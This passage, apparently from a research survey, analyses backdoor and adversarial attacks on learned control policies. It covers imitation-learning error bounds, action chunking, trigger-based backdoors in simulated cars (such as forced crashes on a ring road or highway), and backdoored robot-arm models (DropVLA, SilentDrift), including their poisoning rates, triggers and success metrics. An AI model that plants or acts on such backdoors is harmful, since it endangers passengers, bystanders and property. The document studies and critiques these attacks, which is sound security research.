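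A sharper result by Ross and colleagues carries over much better. They define u as the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This is the cost C(s, a′) of a triggered action at its largest, with the expert in control after the trigger. They prove

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. The proof hands control from the expert to the policy one step at a time and adds up the cost of each change. Since u covers every possible action, it includes actions that only an attacker would choose. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, and in the worst case it is proportional to T. When the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, u is of the order of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, the sum of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on.

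But no expert takes over when the trigger disappears, so the policy has to recover by itself, possibly from a position that wasn't in its training data. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (dataset aggregation), a training method for the version of this problem caused by a policy's own mistakes. They train a policy on an expert's demonstrations, run it, and record the situations it reaches. The expert then gives the correct action for each situation, and they add these answers to the data, train again and repeat.

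After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an expected cost of at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof treats each round as a step of online learning. Over many rounds, the average loss of the successive policies approaches that of the best fixed policy, so at least one of them must do nearly as well in the situations it causes.

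DAgger trains a policy to recover from its own errors. If those errors never move the hand by more than 2 cm, the expert never demonstrates how to recover from 10 cm. When a triggered action moves the hand that far, the policy has no training examples of how to recover. The guarantee doesn't cover its response, because ε_N includes only situations that arose during training.

### Why continuous commands make it worse

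In the quadratic bound, a mistake is any action by the policy that differs from the expert's. This definition works in a video game with six buttons, but a robot's commands are real numbers, and a learned command almost never equals the expert's exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can approximate a smooth function ever more closely as the number of examples grows and still have a mistake rate of 100%. The bound is then T², since ε = 1, which is useless because the total cost can't exceed T.

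They therefore measure how far the commands are from the expert's and ask how much this distance can grow when the policy is in control. They construct a family of tasks in which the machine is stable without any feedback and also stable under the expert. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the learner sees only the demonstrations and doesn't know the machine's dynamics. Even so, for any learning method that produces a smooth policy (with at most random noise that doesn't depend on the state), there is a task in the family on which its cost is at least a constant times

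1.05^H × ε_n,

up to a fixed ceiling. Here H is the number of steps and ε_n is the size of the error that a good learner makes on the expert's own data after n demonstrations. The factor 1.05^H is 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections. Each has two state variables, and the expert's runs show only how to handle the second. With the matrix given earlier for one of them, a policy that copies the expert on the second variable multiplies a deviation in the first by 1.5 + a per step on one machine and by −0.875 + a on the other. The number a describes the policy's reaction to such a deviation, about which the demonstrations contain no information. Stability requires a factor between −1 and 1, but the two factors are always 2.375 apart, so no value of a stabilises both machines. The best compromise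 gives factors of 1.19 and −1.19, which turn a tiny error into one about 5,000 times as large in 50 steps. (Another part of the construction supplies the tiny error, through a function that the policy can't learn exactly.)

Both machines would be stable if the policy did nothing. In the machine whose matrix appears above, the second variable keeps the first from growing. Copying the expert removes this link, so a deviation in the first variable grows by a factor of 1.5 per step unless the policy corrects it. Any correction strong enough to prevent this growth makes the other machine unstable. In simulations of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random commands did better than every policy they trained. The random commands caused larger errors at first, but these didn't build up. During training, the policies' error when run in the simulation rose while their error on held-out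 demonstrations fell, so the usual check on training would have missed the problem.

If the machine is unstable by itself, the factor rises to 2^H, and no learning method or type of policy avoids this if the learner has only the expert's demonstrations. The construction behind this result needs at least 37 state variables for a 50-step task.

An error imposed by an attacker grows in the same way, because the factor of 1.19 acts on any deviation in that direction, whatever its cause. A larger initial error only shortens the time needed to reach a given size, so growing to 1 m takes about 40 steps from 1 mm and about 17 from 5 cm. More demonstrations reduce ε_n, but not a 5 cm error that an attacker has chosen. These results prove that some tasks behave this badly, but only measurements can show whether a particular robot arm does. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation avoids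 the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The bound then grows only in proportion to H.

### How offsets add up inside an action chunk

So far, the policy has been able to react at every step. During an action chunk it can't. In *SilentDrift*, Xu and colleagues model an arm whose commands are changes in position, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). If a backdoor adds an offset δ(t) to each of the K commands in a chunk, the normal commands cancel when one subtracts the undisturbed run, and the deviation at the end is

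E = δ(0) + δ(1) + … + δ(K−1).

Relative commands add up, so an offset of 1 mm in the same direction at each of 50 steps moves the hand 5 cm off course. If the commands were absolute positions and the arm followed them exactly, each would replace the last, and the hand would be only 1 mm off. If the policy used feedback to correct a fifth of the deviation at every step, relative commands would leave the hand at most 1 mm/(1 − 0.8) = 5 mm off.

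Xu and colleagues call this drift "unbounded", which is the wrong word for one chunk of fixed length followed by a competent correction. Their own formula bounds the drift at K times the largest offset, and they acknowledge that the policy gets a fresh observation when it plans the next chunk. Suppose the policy removes 80% of the deviation during each new chunk. If the trigger has gone, the hand is 5 cm off after the triggered chunk, 1 cm after the next one and 2 mm after the one after that. If the trigger stays, every chunk adds another 5 cm, but the deviation levels off at 5/(1 − 0.2) = 6.25 cm. The deviation keeps growing, up to the limit of the arm's reach, only if the policy never corrects its position.

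Their stronger argument is that the deviation may be too large to correct by the time the next image arrives. A deviation of 5 cm is finite but can still put the system outside the policy's region of attraction. We can't tell whether it does from the sum of the offsets, which leaves out the gripper and the object. Their simulations are better evidence. In them, the attack succeeded more often as chunks got longer, until the effect levelled off.

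The sum of the deviations within a chunk depends on how many actions the arm executes before the network runs again. If the network predicts 50 actions but runs again after eight, the sum is at most 8 mm per chunk.

### When looking less often helps

According to Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues' *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), chunking can also make a policy more stable. Their result applies to machines that are stable without feedback, meaning that two copies given the same commands converge. In such a machine, a deviation can grow only through the policy's reactions, as in the two-machine proof. Each time the policy receives a new observation, it may respond to a small deviation with a badly wrong correction. It can't respond while a chunk is running, so the machine has time to settle.

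In a simplified example, each look multiplies the deviation by 10 and each step of the chunk multiplies it by 0.8. After 11 steps the deviation has been multiplied by 10 × 0.8^11 = 0.86, so it shrinks from one chunk to the next. If each look multiplied it by 100, chunks of 21 steps would be enough. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the factor per look. For long enough chunks, Zhang and colleagues prove that the total squared distance from the expert's run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. Their proof assumes that the policy would stabilise the machine if the machine behaved as the policy implicitly predicts, and they leave open how best to ensure this in training.

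Their experiments support the distinction between stable and unstable machines. In a difficult simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, success rose sharply when the arm executed somewhat longer chunks of actions. Predicting more actions without executing them mattered much less. Chunking badly hurt performance in HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, because the runner isn't stable without constant correction.

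The linear model shows how much depends on the machine's behaviour during a 50-step chunk.

| Factor per step without feedback | A 1 cm deviation at the start becomes | An offset of 1 mm at every step adds up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (stable) | 0.00001 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 1 (neutral) | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| 1.1 (unstable) | 117 cm | 116 cm |

The arm in *SilentDrift* is neutral, so two such arms that start 1 cm apart and receive the same relative movements finish 1 cm apart. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires this gap to be multiplied by a factor below 1, so that it shrinks. They argue that robot arms usually meet this condition when the policy commands the position of the hand and a fast low-level controller moves it there. The argument is convincing for absolute positions, since two arms with the same target end up in the same place, but it doesn't extend to the purely relative commands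 used in the 5 cm calculation. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe arms that are commanded in different ways.

For a stable machine, Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the machine and policy together are stable in the sense defined earlier, with ρ replaced by its square root. With ρ = 0.8, the bound on a deviation left by a triggered chunk is multiplied by 0.89 at each step once the commands are normal again. The theorem doesn't bound the error in the triggered chunk itself, because its error term is measured on demonstrations without a trigger. An attacker who can choose offsets of 5 cm instead of 1 mm can push even a stable arm a long way before the chunk ends.

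For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing how demonstrations are collected. They add random noise to the expert's commands while the machine runs but record the commands the expert intended, so the data show how the expert recovers. They mix these runs with undisturbed ones. In HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as DAgger and did not require querying the expert repeatedly. One noise level, which they call sizable, changed each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. A backdoor trigger that switches a joint from full effort in one direction to full effort in the other changes the command by 2.

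The guarantee for this method also holds only while deviations stay small. Roughly, if the policy's commands are accurate to within (1 − ρ)/C times r throughout a tube of radius r around the expert's path, the machine never leaves the tube. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.8, a 1 cm tube requires commands accurate to 1 mm. A triggered action that moves the hand 5 cm takes it out of that tube in one step, and the proof doesn't cover what the policy does from there.

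## Games and simulated driving: how few attacked steps are enough

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an early count, from simulation, of how many wrong actions it takes to ruin a run. The attack adds an adversarial perturbation to the input of an untampered policy at run time. This is a small disturbance calculated to make the network output an action the attacker chose. Unlike a backdoor, the attack plants nothing during training and has no fixed trigger pattern. But the car responds to a wrong steering command in the same way whichever attack caused it, so the results still show how much damage one action can do.

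### One steering command in a racing simulator

Sun and colleagues tested their main method, the Critical Point attack, in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy they attacked controlled only the steering, as a number from −1 to 1.

They first trained a separate network to predict the car's next state from its present state and steering command. By running this network repeatedly, they could forecast a few steps of driving. At every control step they forecast where the car would be three steps later without interference. They then made the same forecast for each of 200 steering commands, assuming that the car carried out the command for one step and the normal policy steered after that. The danger of a command is

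D = |T(s′) − T(s)|,

where T is the distance from the centre of the road, s′ the forecast state after the wrong command and s the forecast state without it. They attacked only when some command pushed D above a set threshold. In one run, no command was dangerous enough at step 36, but at step 64 one of them would have carried the car far off its line by step 67.

D measures deviation in one direction only, after a fixed delay. It excludes everything that happens later, whereas the cost C includes all future reward. Sun and colleagues also tried to forecast the reward, but their forecasts became inaccurate over longer periods.

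To check D's forecasts, they tried the same commands at the same moments in TORCS itself and recorded which ones ended in a crash. The forecasts were right 81.5% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how common crashes were. If 80% of the commands were harmless, always forecasting "harmless" would be right 80% of the time.

Across 2,000 episodes with various thresholds, a single attacked step lowered the reward most when the threshold was about 0.82. These attacks "usually" made the car collide or lose control, but Sun and colleagues give no collision rate. A lower threshold allows attacks that would barely move the car off its line, while a higher one makes a suitable moment hard to find.

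An older method, used for comparison, attacks whenever the policy strongly prefers one action to the others. The comparison used a second TORCS agent, trained to choose among seven steering positions. The older method needed about 80 attacked steps out of 400 to achieve the same effect as one well-chosen step. It tended to attack on a straight, where the agent earns a lot of reward and so strongly prefers its usual action. The Critical Point attack tended to choose a corner, where the car was less stable. How strongly a policy prefers an action is therefore a poor guide to what happens if it takes a different one.

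In the video games Pong and Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to hit a ball. The Critical Point attack needed at least two wrong moves to make the paddle miss, and the older method needed six in Pong and five in Breakout.

Sun and colleagues also trained a second network, the antagonist, to choose by trial and error which few steps to attack in each episode and which wrong actions to cause. To reduce the reward significantly, it needed one step against Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), two against a cart balancing a pole, three against a two-legged walker and five against HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. Each step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so they conclude that the antagonist can break down an agent within 20 milliseconds. That figure is the total time under attack. The robot may have taken much longer to fail, because the antagonist could spread its steps over the whole episode.

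An action-level backdoor has less freedom than either method. The Critical Point attack could pick the worst of 200 commands at each moment, while the backdoor always produces the same one. If that command is "hard left" and the car is close to the right-hand edge, it may bring the car back towards the centre. The TORCS result measures the harm from the worst command at a very bad moment, so the average harm from a fixed command at a random moment must be smaller.

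### A backdoor for costly moments only

Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, tested a real backdoor with one fixed action per game, and activated it only where that action would cost the most. They rank the states by

V(s) = Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, a†),

where a† is the backdoor's action and Q\* the expected total reward under the best possible policy π\*. This is the cost C(s, a′) of a triggered action, with an ideal policy in control before and after it. They estimate it by running a simulator.

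In Breakout, for example, the backdoor makes the paddle stay still when it should move right. Like the wrong move in Pong, this does almost no harm unless the ball is close.

The BadRL paper compared its attack with TrojDRL, an older backdoor by other researchers. TrojDRL kept its trigger on at consecutive steps until it had attacked twice as many steps as BadRL or the game ended. The table gives averages over 150 episodes per game.

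| Game | BadRL: steps with trigger | BadRL: performance lost | TrojDRL: steps with trigger | TrojDRL: attack success rate (action) | TrojDRL: performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.69% | 100% | 12.47% | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.47% | 84.9% | 1.04% | 26.8% | 3.1% |
| Qbert | 0.99% | 75.9% | 2.02% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 4.90% | 76.1% | 8.62% | 15.9% | 32.6% |

BadRL produced its chosen action every time the trigger appeared, but TrojDRL usually failed to, except in Pong. The small losses TrojDRL caused in the other three games could therefore be due to a trigger that rarely worked. Pong is the only fair test of timing because both backdoors forced the action almost every time there. In that game, the well-timed BadRL attack did more damage than TrojDRL with fewer than half as many attacked steps.

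These shares of an episode are small, but each covers more than one action. A share of 0.47% is one step in 213, and 4.90% is one in 20. Unlike a car after a crash, the agent in Pong or Breakout restarts from a fresh position after a missed ball, so an attacker needs several misses to destroy the score.

The same data show that forced actions and performance losses are only loosely connected. Cui and colleagues also tested a variant of BadRL with a different trigger. In Pong, the variant attacked 2.63% of the steps and had a 100% attack success rate, the same as BadRL's, but the agent lost only 59% of its performance.

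The reported losses are percentages without the underlying scores, and the baseline isn't quite clear. If the loss is relative to a normally trained agent, as it is defined, TrojDRL's agent would have played Qbert at 95% of the normal level with the trigger and at 78% without it, which makes little sense for an attack. This ambiguity matters less for BadRL, whose agents kept 94% to 100% of normal performance when no trigger appeared.

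### Backdoored cars in three simulators

Several groups have planted backdoors in simulated cars and used the movements of other vehicles as the trigger, so an attacker would only need to drive nearby. In their traffic study, Li and colleagues computed the states from which another driver can bring about the trigger conditions, and they included experiments on a ring road. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, tested a highway, a two-way road and a roundabout. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded driving.

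| | Li and colleagues | Yu and Liu | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | SUMO | highway-env | MetaDrive |
| Speeds and gaps | About 4 m/s, 2.2 m behind a car at 2 m/s | Highway: 21–27 m/s at the start, cars 18–26 m apart | Wrong action when another vehicle is more than 10 m away |
| Trigger | A combination of two speeds and a gap | Another car's manoeuvres over 4 or 5 time steps | The paths of two other cars |
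| Wrong behaviour | Accelerating towards the car in front | Seeking a crash for a set period | A sudden left turn or sudden braking |
| With trigger | Crash after about 1 s in the run shown | Crash in over 98.5% of cases | 31–100% of trips failed |
| Without trigger | No collisions | Reward within 3.1% of a clean model's | 0–45% of trips failed |

In each study, the trigger condition also determines when the wrong action occurs. The results therefore show whether a crash follows in the chosen situation, but not how the outcome would change if the same action came earlier or later. Sun and colleagues tested this effect of timing for their attack.

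### Nine steps without braking

On Li and colleagues' ring road, 21 vehicles follow one another round a 230 m lane. A neural network drives one of them, and the attacker drives the car in front of it. In the run they show, the attacker manoeuvres for 0.5 s to bring about the trigger state, which doesn't include the time the trigger is active. The backdoored car hits the one in front about a second later.

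When the trigger activates, the backdoored car is moving at about 4 m/s, 2.2 m behind a car moving at about 2 m/s. At constant speeds the gap would close in 1.1 s. With the triggered acceleration of 0.5 m/s², it closes in 0.98 s. The trigger is dangerous because the car doesn't brake, since the acceleration brings the crash forward by only about a tenth of a second.

We can work out how long it has to brake if we assume the car in front holds its speed. After t seconds of triggered acceleration, the closing speed is 2 + 0.5t and the gap is 2.2 − 2t − 0.25t². The deceleration needed to avoid contact is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap.

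| Triggered steps of 0.1 s | Closing speed | Gap left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m/s | 2.20 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| 1 | 2.05 m/s | 2.00 m | 1.1 m/s² |
| 5 | 2.25 m/s | 1.14 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| 8 | 2.40 m/s | 0.44 m | 6.5 m/s² |
| 9 | 2.45 m/s | 0.20 m | 15.2 m/s² |

One triggered step makes almost no difference, since gentle braking still prevents the collision. With brakes that can slow the car at 7 m/s², it can recover after eight triggered steps but not after nine. This crash therefore happens only if the wrong action continues for most of a second.

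The acceleration probably continues, because of how Li and colleagues define the trigger. A state is a trigger if the backdoored car, by accelerating at 0.5 m/s² for one second, would cover more ground than the gap plus the distance travelled by the car in front. (They count 0.5 m for the acceleration, where the usual formula ½at² gives 0.25 m.) Accelerating raises the car's speed and shrinks the gap, so the condition holds by a growing margin until the crash, unless the car in front speeds up. A coloured cube on a table, by contrast, doesn't depend on the robot's movements, and somebody can take it away.

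Li and colleagues also report that over 99% of 1,000 randomly chosen starting states could be steered into the trigger set, some of them up to 10 s in advance. They give no overall collision rate, so we can't tell how often reaching the trigger set would lead to a crash like the one in their example.

### Seconds of wrong driving on a highway

Yu and Liu's policy chooses among five manoeuvres: turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up and slow down. A separate controller converts the chosen manoeuvre into steering and throttle. The trigger is another car changing speed and lane in a particular order. No single observation contains the whole sequence, so the network has a memory to recognise it.

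When the pattern is complete, the policy uses whatever manoeuvres it can to crash the car into any vehicle it can hit, which makes this a policy-level backdoor. The attack success rate of over 98.5% is the share of triggered runs in which the car crashes within a period that Yu and Liu set in training. It therefore measures outcomes, unlike the rates for TrojDRL and BadRL. A longer period leaves more time for a crash, so the rate applies only to the period they chose.

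A rough calculation shows why the crash needs more than one action. Suppose the backdoored car and the car in front are both travelling at 24 m/s, with 17 m between their bumpers. The backdoored car accelerates at 3 m/s² up to the 30 m/s limit. It closes 6 m of the gap in the first 2 s and the other 11 m in the next 1.8 s, so the collision comes after 3.8 s. If normal driving resumed after one second, the gap would still be 15.5 m and closing at only 3 m/s, so braking at 0.3 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision.

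Swerving into a neighbouring car takes less time. With 2 m between them and a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the cars touch after 1.2 s, which is still about a dozen control steps at ten per second. In dense traffic, cars moving at similar speeds can come very close without much danger from a brief error, because their relative speeds are low. The same error in front of a stationary obstacle leaves far less time to correct it.

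### Failed trips and the trips that would have failed anyway

Chen and colleagues measured the share of trips in which the car didn't reach its destination. They ran 100 trips per condition and tested the backdoored agents with and without the trigger, so their results account for trips that would have failed anyway.

In their main test, the agents learned with an algorithm called Coptidice, and the triggered action was a sudden left turn. On easy maps, these agents never failed without the trigger and failed in 90% to 100% of trips with it. On harder maps, with crossroads and roundabouts, the effect was less clear. In the weakest case for these agents, failures rose from 21% to 56%, so the trigger accounts for about 35 percentage points of them. An agent that had learned by plain imitation failed in 35% of trips on hard maps without the trigger and in 31% with it. With 100 trips in each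 group, that difference is well within chance. (Two of their tables seem to swap some results for medium and hard maps. The overall range for left turns is the same in both.)

A trip can fail without a crash. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that turned left and hit the roadside, but sudden braking also caused up to 100% of trips to fail. A car that brakes once on an empty road and then drives on will arrive late, but its trip fails only if something hits it or it stays stopped. It is plausible that the car stays stopped, since the wrong action occurs when another vehicle is more than 10 m away. After the car has stopped and the others have driven on, that distance keeps growing, so the condition may remain true. Braking would then prolong the condition that triggers it, as the wrong action does on the ring road.

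Chen and colleagues also measure how far the car is from a clean agent's path, averaged over the trip. On an easy map this was about 1.5 m without the trigger, about 107 m with a triggered left turn and about 91 m with triggered braking. The measure compares positions at the same moment, so if one car stops, for example after hitting the roadside, the distance keeps growing as the clean one drives on. Braking doesn't move the car sideways, yet its figure is nearly as high as the left turn's, so most of this deviation is distance that the car failed to cover.

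Chen and colleagues tested a defence that smooths the recorded paths before training, and its effect depended on the attacked action. Smoothing reduced failures from triggered braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but failures from triggered left turns stayed at 100%. They suggest that smoothing can't handle the combination of steering and speed in a turn. Another possible explanation is that smoothing weakens both actions, and weaker braking only slows the car, while a weaker turn still takes it out of its lane and off the road a little later.

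Such a backdoor can cause a crash that nobody specifically intended. Agents trained only on examples of the full trigger failed in 78% to 100% of trips when traffic merely resembled the trigger, such as when one car passed instead of two. Further training reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 13%.

### From a fooled detector to a crash

The simulated cars received measurements or precomputed features, so none had to recognise anything in a camera image. The car in SUMO received its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The policy in highway-env received positions, speeds and headings, and the one in MetaDrive received features computed by the simulator. The policy in TORCS received the car's speed, its distance from the centre of the road and other sensor values. In every case, the output went more or less directly to the controls, so an error in the output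 led to a wrong command.

Many real self-driving cars run software with several stages. A detector finds objects in camera images, a tracker follows them over time, a planner chooses a path and a controller carries it out. Fooling the detector causes a crash only if none of the later stages corrects the error.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, which its detector can normally see from 80 m. From that distance, an attack blinds the detector for two seconds, or 20 frames at ten per second. A test of the detector alone would record an attack success rate of 100% over those frames. But the car is still 40 m from the lorry when the detector works again, and braking at 7 m/s², it can stop in 28.6 m. To cause a collision, the attack would have to last until the car is less than 28.6 m away.

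Fooling the detector throughout the car's approach is harder than fooling it in single frames. If an attack hid the lorry in 90% of frames and the errors were independent, it would hide it in ten consecutive frames only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Otherwise the detector would detect the lorry at least once, and a tracker might keep track of it for the next half second. Errors in neighbouring frames aren't independent, though, because the images are similar. An attack that works at one distance may therefore work for a long run of frames and then stop working altogether as the car gets nearer.

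Chen and colleagues avoided visual triggers because such patterns are sensitive to viewing angle, distance and lighting. A pattern that works from one position may be useless from another, and a moving car changes its position relative to the pattern in every frame.

This filtering helps only against errors in perception. If the backdoor is in the planner, or in a single network that turns sensor data into steering, the later stages receive a wrong command with nothing to contradict it. A high attack success rate against a detector therefore doesn't imply the same crash risk as a high rate against a driving policy, and the only way to compare the risks is to run the complete driving system.

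### What the simulators leave out

Real brakes and steering take time to respond. In the ring-road example, suppose the brakes act 0.2 s after the policy's command and the car keeps its speed until then. The car can then avoid the collision after six triggered steps but not after seven. With instant brakes, it could avoid the collision even after eight.

Delay can also soften a brief wrong action, depending on what causes the delay. If a steering motor needs a second to turn from one extreme to the other, a triggered step of 0.1 s moves it through at most a tenth of its range, so a simulator that applies the whole command at once exaggerates the effect. If the motor lags but eventually responds in full, the car receives the same total steering, only later and more gradually. Yu and Liu describe their cars with a kinematic model, which relates position, speed and heading without calculating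 the forces on the tyres, so it can't show the skid that a sudden turn at highway speed could well cause.

SUMO and highway-env also simulate the other drivers. Both use the intelligent driver model, in which a car adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, and highway-env adds a rule for changing lanes. Real drivers can also react to a car they see behind them in the mirror. If an innocent driver were in the front car on the ring road and accelerated at 2 m/s² as soon as the trigger became active, the gap would never close. At 1 m/s² the cars would still touch, but after 1.3 s and at a closing speed of 1.3 m/s instead of 2.5 m/s. Reactions can also cause collisions, for example when a driver swerves to avoid one car and hits another.

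The largest omission from these measures is how much damage a crash does. Yu and Liu's reward function subtracts the same penalty for every crash, whatever the speed, and Chen and colleagues count a trip that ends against the roadside as one failure like any other. The collision on the ring road happens at a closing speed of about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), which may dent a bumper. That suits its purpose, since Li and colleagues describe it as an attempt to claim on the insurance. A collision rate counts it the same as a car leaving a highway at 25 m/s and hitting a barrier head-on, although a car carries a hundred times as much kinetic energy at that speed as at 2.5 m/s.

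## Simulated robot arms: dropped objects and missed grasps

A robot arm at a table moves far more slowly than a car, so the effect of a wrong command depends less on speed than on what the hand is doing. The arm can drop a bowl it is carrying or miss one it is reaching for. *DropVLA*, a backdoor for VLAs, causes drops by opening the gripper, and *SilentDrift*, another VLA backdoor, causes misses by pushing the hand off course. Both teams ran their simulations in LIBERO, a benchmark with suites of ten tabletop tasks, such as picking up a black bowl and placing it on a plate.

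### A forced release just after lifting

In *DropVLA*, Xu and colleagues altered between 0.31% and 5% of the demonstrations for the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, then trained OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, on the full set. The trigger was a red spot in the camera image, a word added to the instruction, or both. It appeared when the object first rose from the table past a set height and stayed on until the object fell back below it. An attack succeeded if the policy opened the gripper within 0.05 s of the trigger's appearance. The table gives the ASR, which here measures how often the policy took this action, averaged over three training runs.

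| Trigger | 5% of demonstrations altered | 1.25% altered | 0.31% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red spot only | 99.67% | 99.83% | 98.67% |
| Word only | 100% | 66.67% | 31.17% |
| Both | 100% | 99.67% | 98.17% |

With the red spot alone, the gripper opened after 7 to 9 milliseconds on average. Without a trigger, these models kept 98.5% to 99.2% of a clean model's task success.

The lower averages for the word-only trigger probably don't reflect how any individual model behaved. The standard deviation at 1.25% is 57 percentage points, which is consistent with the backdoor working nearly always in two runs and almost never in a third.

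We can learn little about what happened to the bowl from an attack success in this table. Even if the fingers let go at once, the bowl would fall only 1.2 cm in 0.05 s, so the attack succeeds before the bowl has moved far. Xu and colleagues report the ASR, the reaction time and the success rate without the trigger, but not how many triggered episodes still ended with the bowl on the plate.

### How many actions the trigger forces

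Xu and colleagues describe the 0.05 s window as 25 control steps at 500 steps per second. These are presumably the simulator's time steps, with each of the policy's actions covering many of them. The policy can't be acting 500 times a second, because LIBERO-Spatial episodes last at most 220 steps, and at that rate the arm would have only 0.44 s to find a bowl, lift it and carry it to a plate. If the policy issued 20 actions a second, the window would be exactly one action long.

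The model also outputs actions in chunks of eight. A trigger that appeared partway through a chunk would have no effect until the chunk ended, so reaction times this short suggest that the network ran again as soon as the trigger came on. If the arm then carried out all eight actions at 20 per second, a single triggered inference could hold the gripper open for 0.4 s. An object falls 78 cm in that time, so a bowl released just above the table would have landed well before the policy received another image.

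How long the trigger lasts also depends on what happens to the object. Suppose the arm is lifting the bowl at 0.2 m/s and the fingers let go exactly at the threshold. The bowl rises another 2 mm and falls back past the threshold after 0.04 s, which turns the trigger off. But if the bowl catches on a finger, the policy keeps receiving the trigger. Because the trigger stays on until the bowl drops, the experiment can't show whether one open command would have been enough.

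The rule also makes the drop short, because the object has only just left the table when it is released, though Xu and colleagues call the threshold a safety-critical decision point. If the threshold were 5 cm above the table, the bowl would land at about 1 m/s, with a sixteenth of the energy of a fall from 80 cm. The near-perfect success rates are therefore for drops that probably do the bowl little harm.

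### Whether the arm picks the object up again

The DropVLA experiments did not measure damage or regrasping. The nearest evidence comes from *TMT* (2026), a backdoor-detection paper that includes a separate run of DropVLA on the longer tasks of LIBERO-10. In that run, task success fell from 94.0% without the trigger to 0.0% with it, and the forced gripper opening could lead to repeated failed attempts to grasp the object.

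The arm evidently tried again, at least in some runs. But the trigger may have reappeared each time the object rose past the threshold, in which case the arm could regrasp perfectly and still never carry anything to its destination. The zero therefore doesn't show that a policy can't recover from one forced release. To measure that, the experimenters would have to keep the trigger off after the first drop.

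A policy without a backdoor may not handle a dropped object well either. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a study of how much VLAs rely on memorised movements, describes a model that was told to put salad dressing in a basket after the experimenters had removed the dressing from the scene. The hand still moved to the bottle's usual place and closed. A bowl that falls straight down from a low height lands near its usual place, so a memorised movement might still pick it up, but if the bowl rolls away, the policy has to look for it.

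### Leaving out runs without a trigger

Xu and colleagues also took models trained on LIBERO-Spatial and tested them, without further training, on another task suite, LIBERO-Goal. In many of these runs, the arm never lifted an object past the threshold, so the trigger never appeared, and the ASR excludes those runs.

| Trigger | Runs in which the trigger could appear | ASR in those runs | Forced openings in all 200 runs |
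|---|---|---|---|
| Red spot only | 134 | 96.27% | 129 (64.5%) |
| Both | 110 | 99.09% | 109 (54.5%) |
| Word only | 138 | 0.72% | 1 (0.5%) |

The exclusion makes sense for measuring how reliably the trigger produces the action. The last column is more useful for estimating harm, and it reverses the order of the two strongest attacks. The combined trigger works slightly more often once an object has been lifted, but the model trained with it lifts fewer objects, so it has fewer to drop.

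### Twenty per cent on a real arm

The physical test used a seven-joint Franka arm and a different VLA, π0-fast. The trigger was a blue cube on the table, and the three tasks involved moving a cup and a piece of fried chicken. The attack succeeded in 40 of 200 trials (20%).

Xu and colleagues attribute the low rate to the cube's position in the camera image, which shifts as the arm moves even though the cube stays in one place on the table. Their simulations make this plausible. When they moved the red spot from its usual corner to the centre of the image, the ASR of the model trained on the spot alone fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. Moving it to the bottom right corner lowered the rate only to 85.5%. Changing the spot's shape, size or opacity made no difference.

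The change of model is probably not the main reason for the low rate. *AttackVLA*, by Li and colleagues, reports an average success rate of 94% for the same backdoor, under its earlier name TabVLA, on π0-fast in simulation with the visual trigger. However, a real cube under real lighting also differs from a drawn spot in ways unrelated to its position. Testing the explanation would require trials with a fixed camera and the same cube.

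It is less clear what the 20% success rate counts than what caused it. The DropVLA paper refers to a separate definition of success for the physical trials but doesn't give it. Li and colleagues report a physical test of this backdoor with the same model, type of arm, trigger object, share of altered demonstrations, number of trials (200) and success rate (20%). It looks like the same experiment, but they count trials in which the arm stays still as successes, which fits this backdoor poorly. Their photographs of a drop show that the backdoor sometimes made a real arm let go of its load, but not that it did so in one in five trials.

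A count of drops would also need a comparison with trials without the cube. Li and colleagues trained models with a different backdoor for the same kind of arm, and these completed only 60% of the trials that had no trigger. Some of the failures may have been ordinary drops.

### A drift during the final approach

The backdoor in *SilentDrift* acts before the arm grasps the object. The trigger was activated when the hand came within 15 cm of the object, and the hand then drifted sideways and closed beside it. Xu and colleagues tested two VLAs, VLA-Adapter and π0, on four LIBERO suites.

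Their ASR is the share of normal task success that the trigger removes:

ASR = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀,

where S₀ is the backdoored model's success rate without the trigger and S₁ its success rate with it. The average was 93.2% for VLA-Adapter and 92.7% for π0. This definition avoids crediting the attack with tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Rearranging it gives the success rate that remained, S₁ = S₀(1 − ASR).

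| Suite | VLA-Adapter's success without the trigger | ASR (lost task success) | Success with the trigger, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.8% | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 97.4% | 97.1% | 2.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.2% | 88.7% | 10.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 88.8% | 91.4% | 7.6% |

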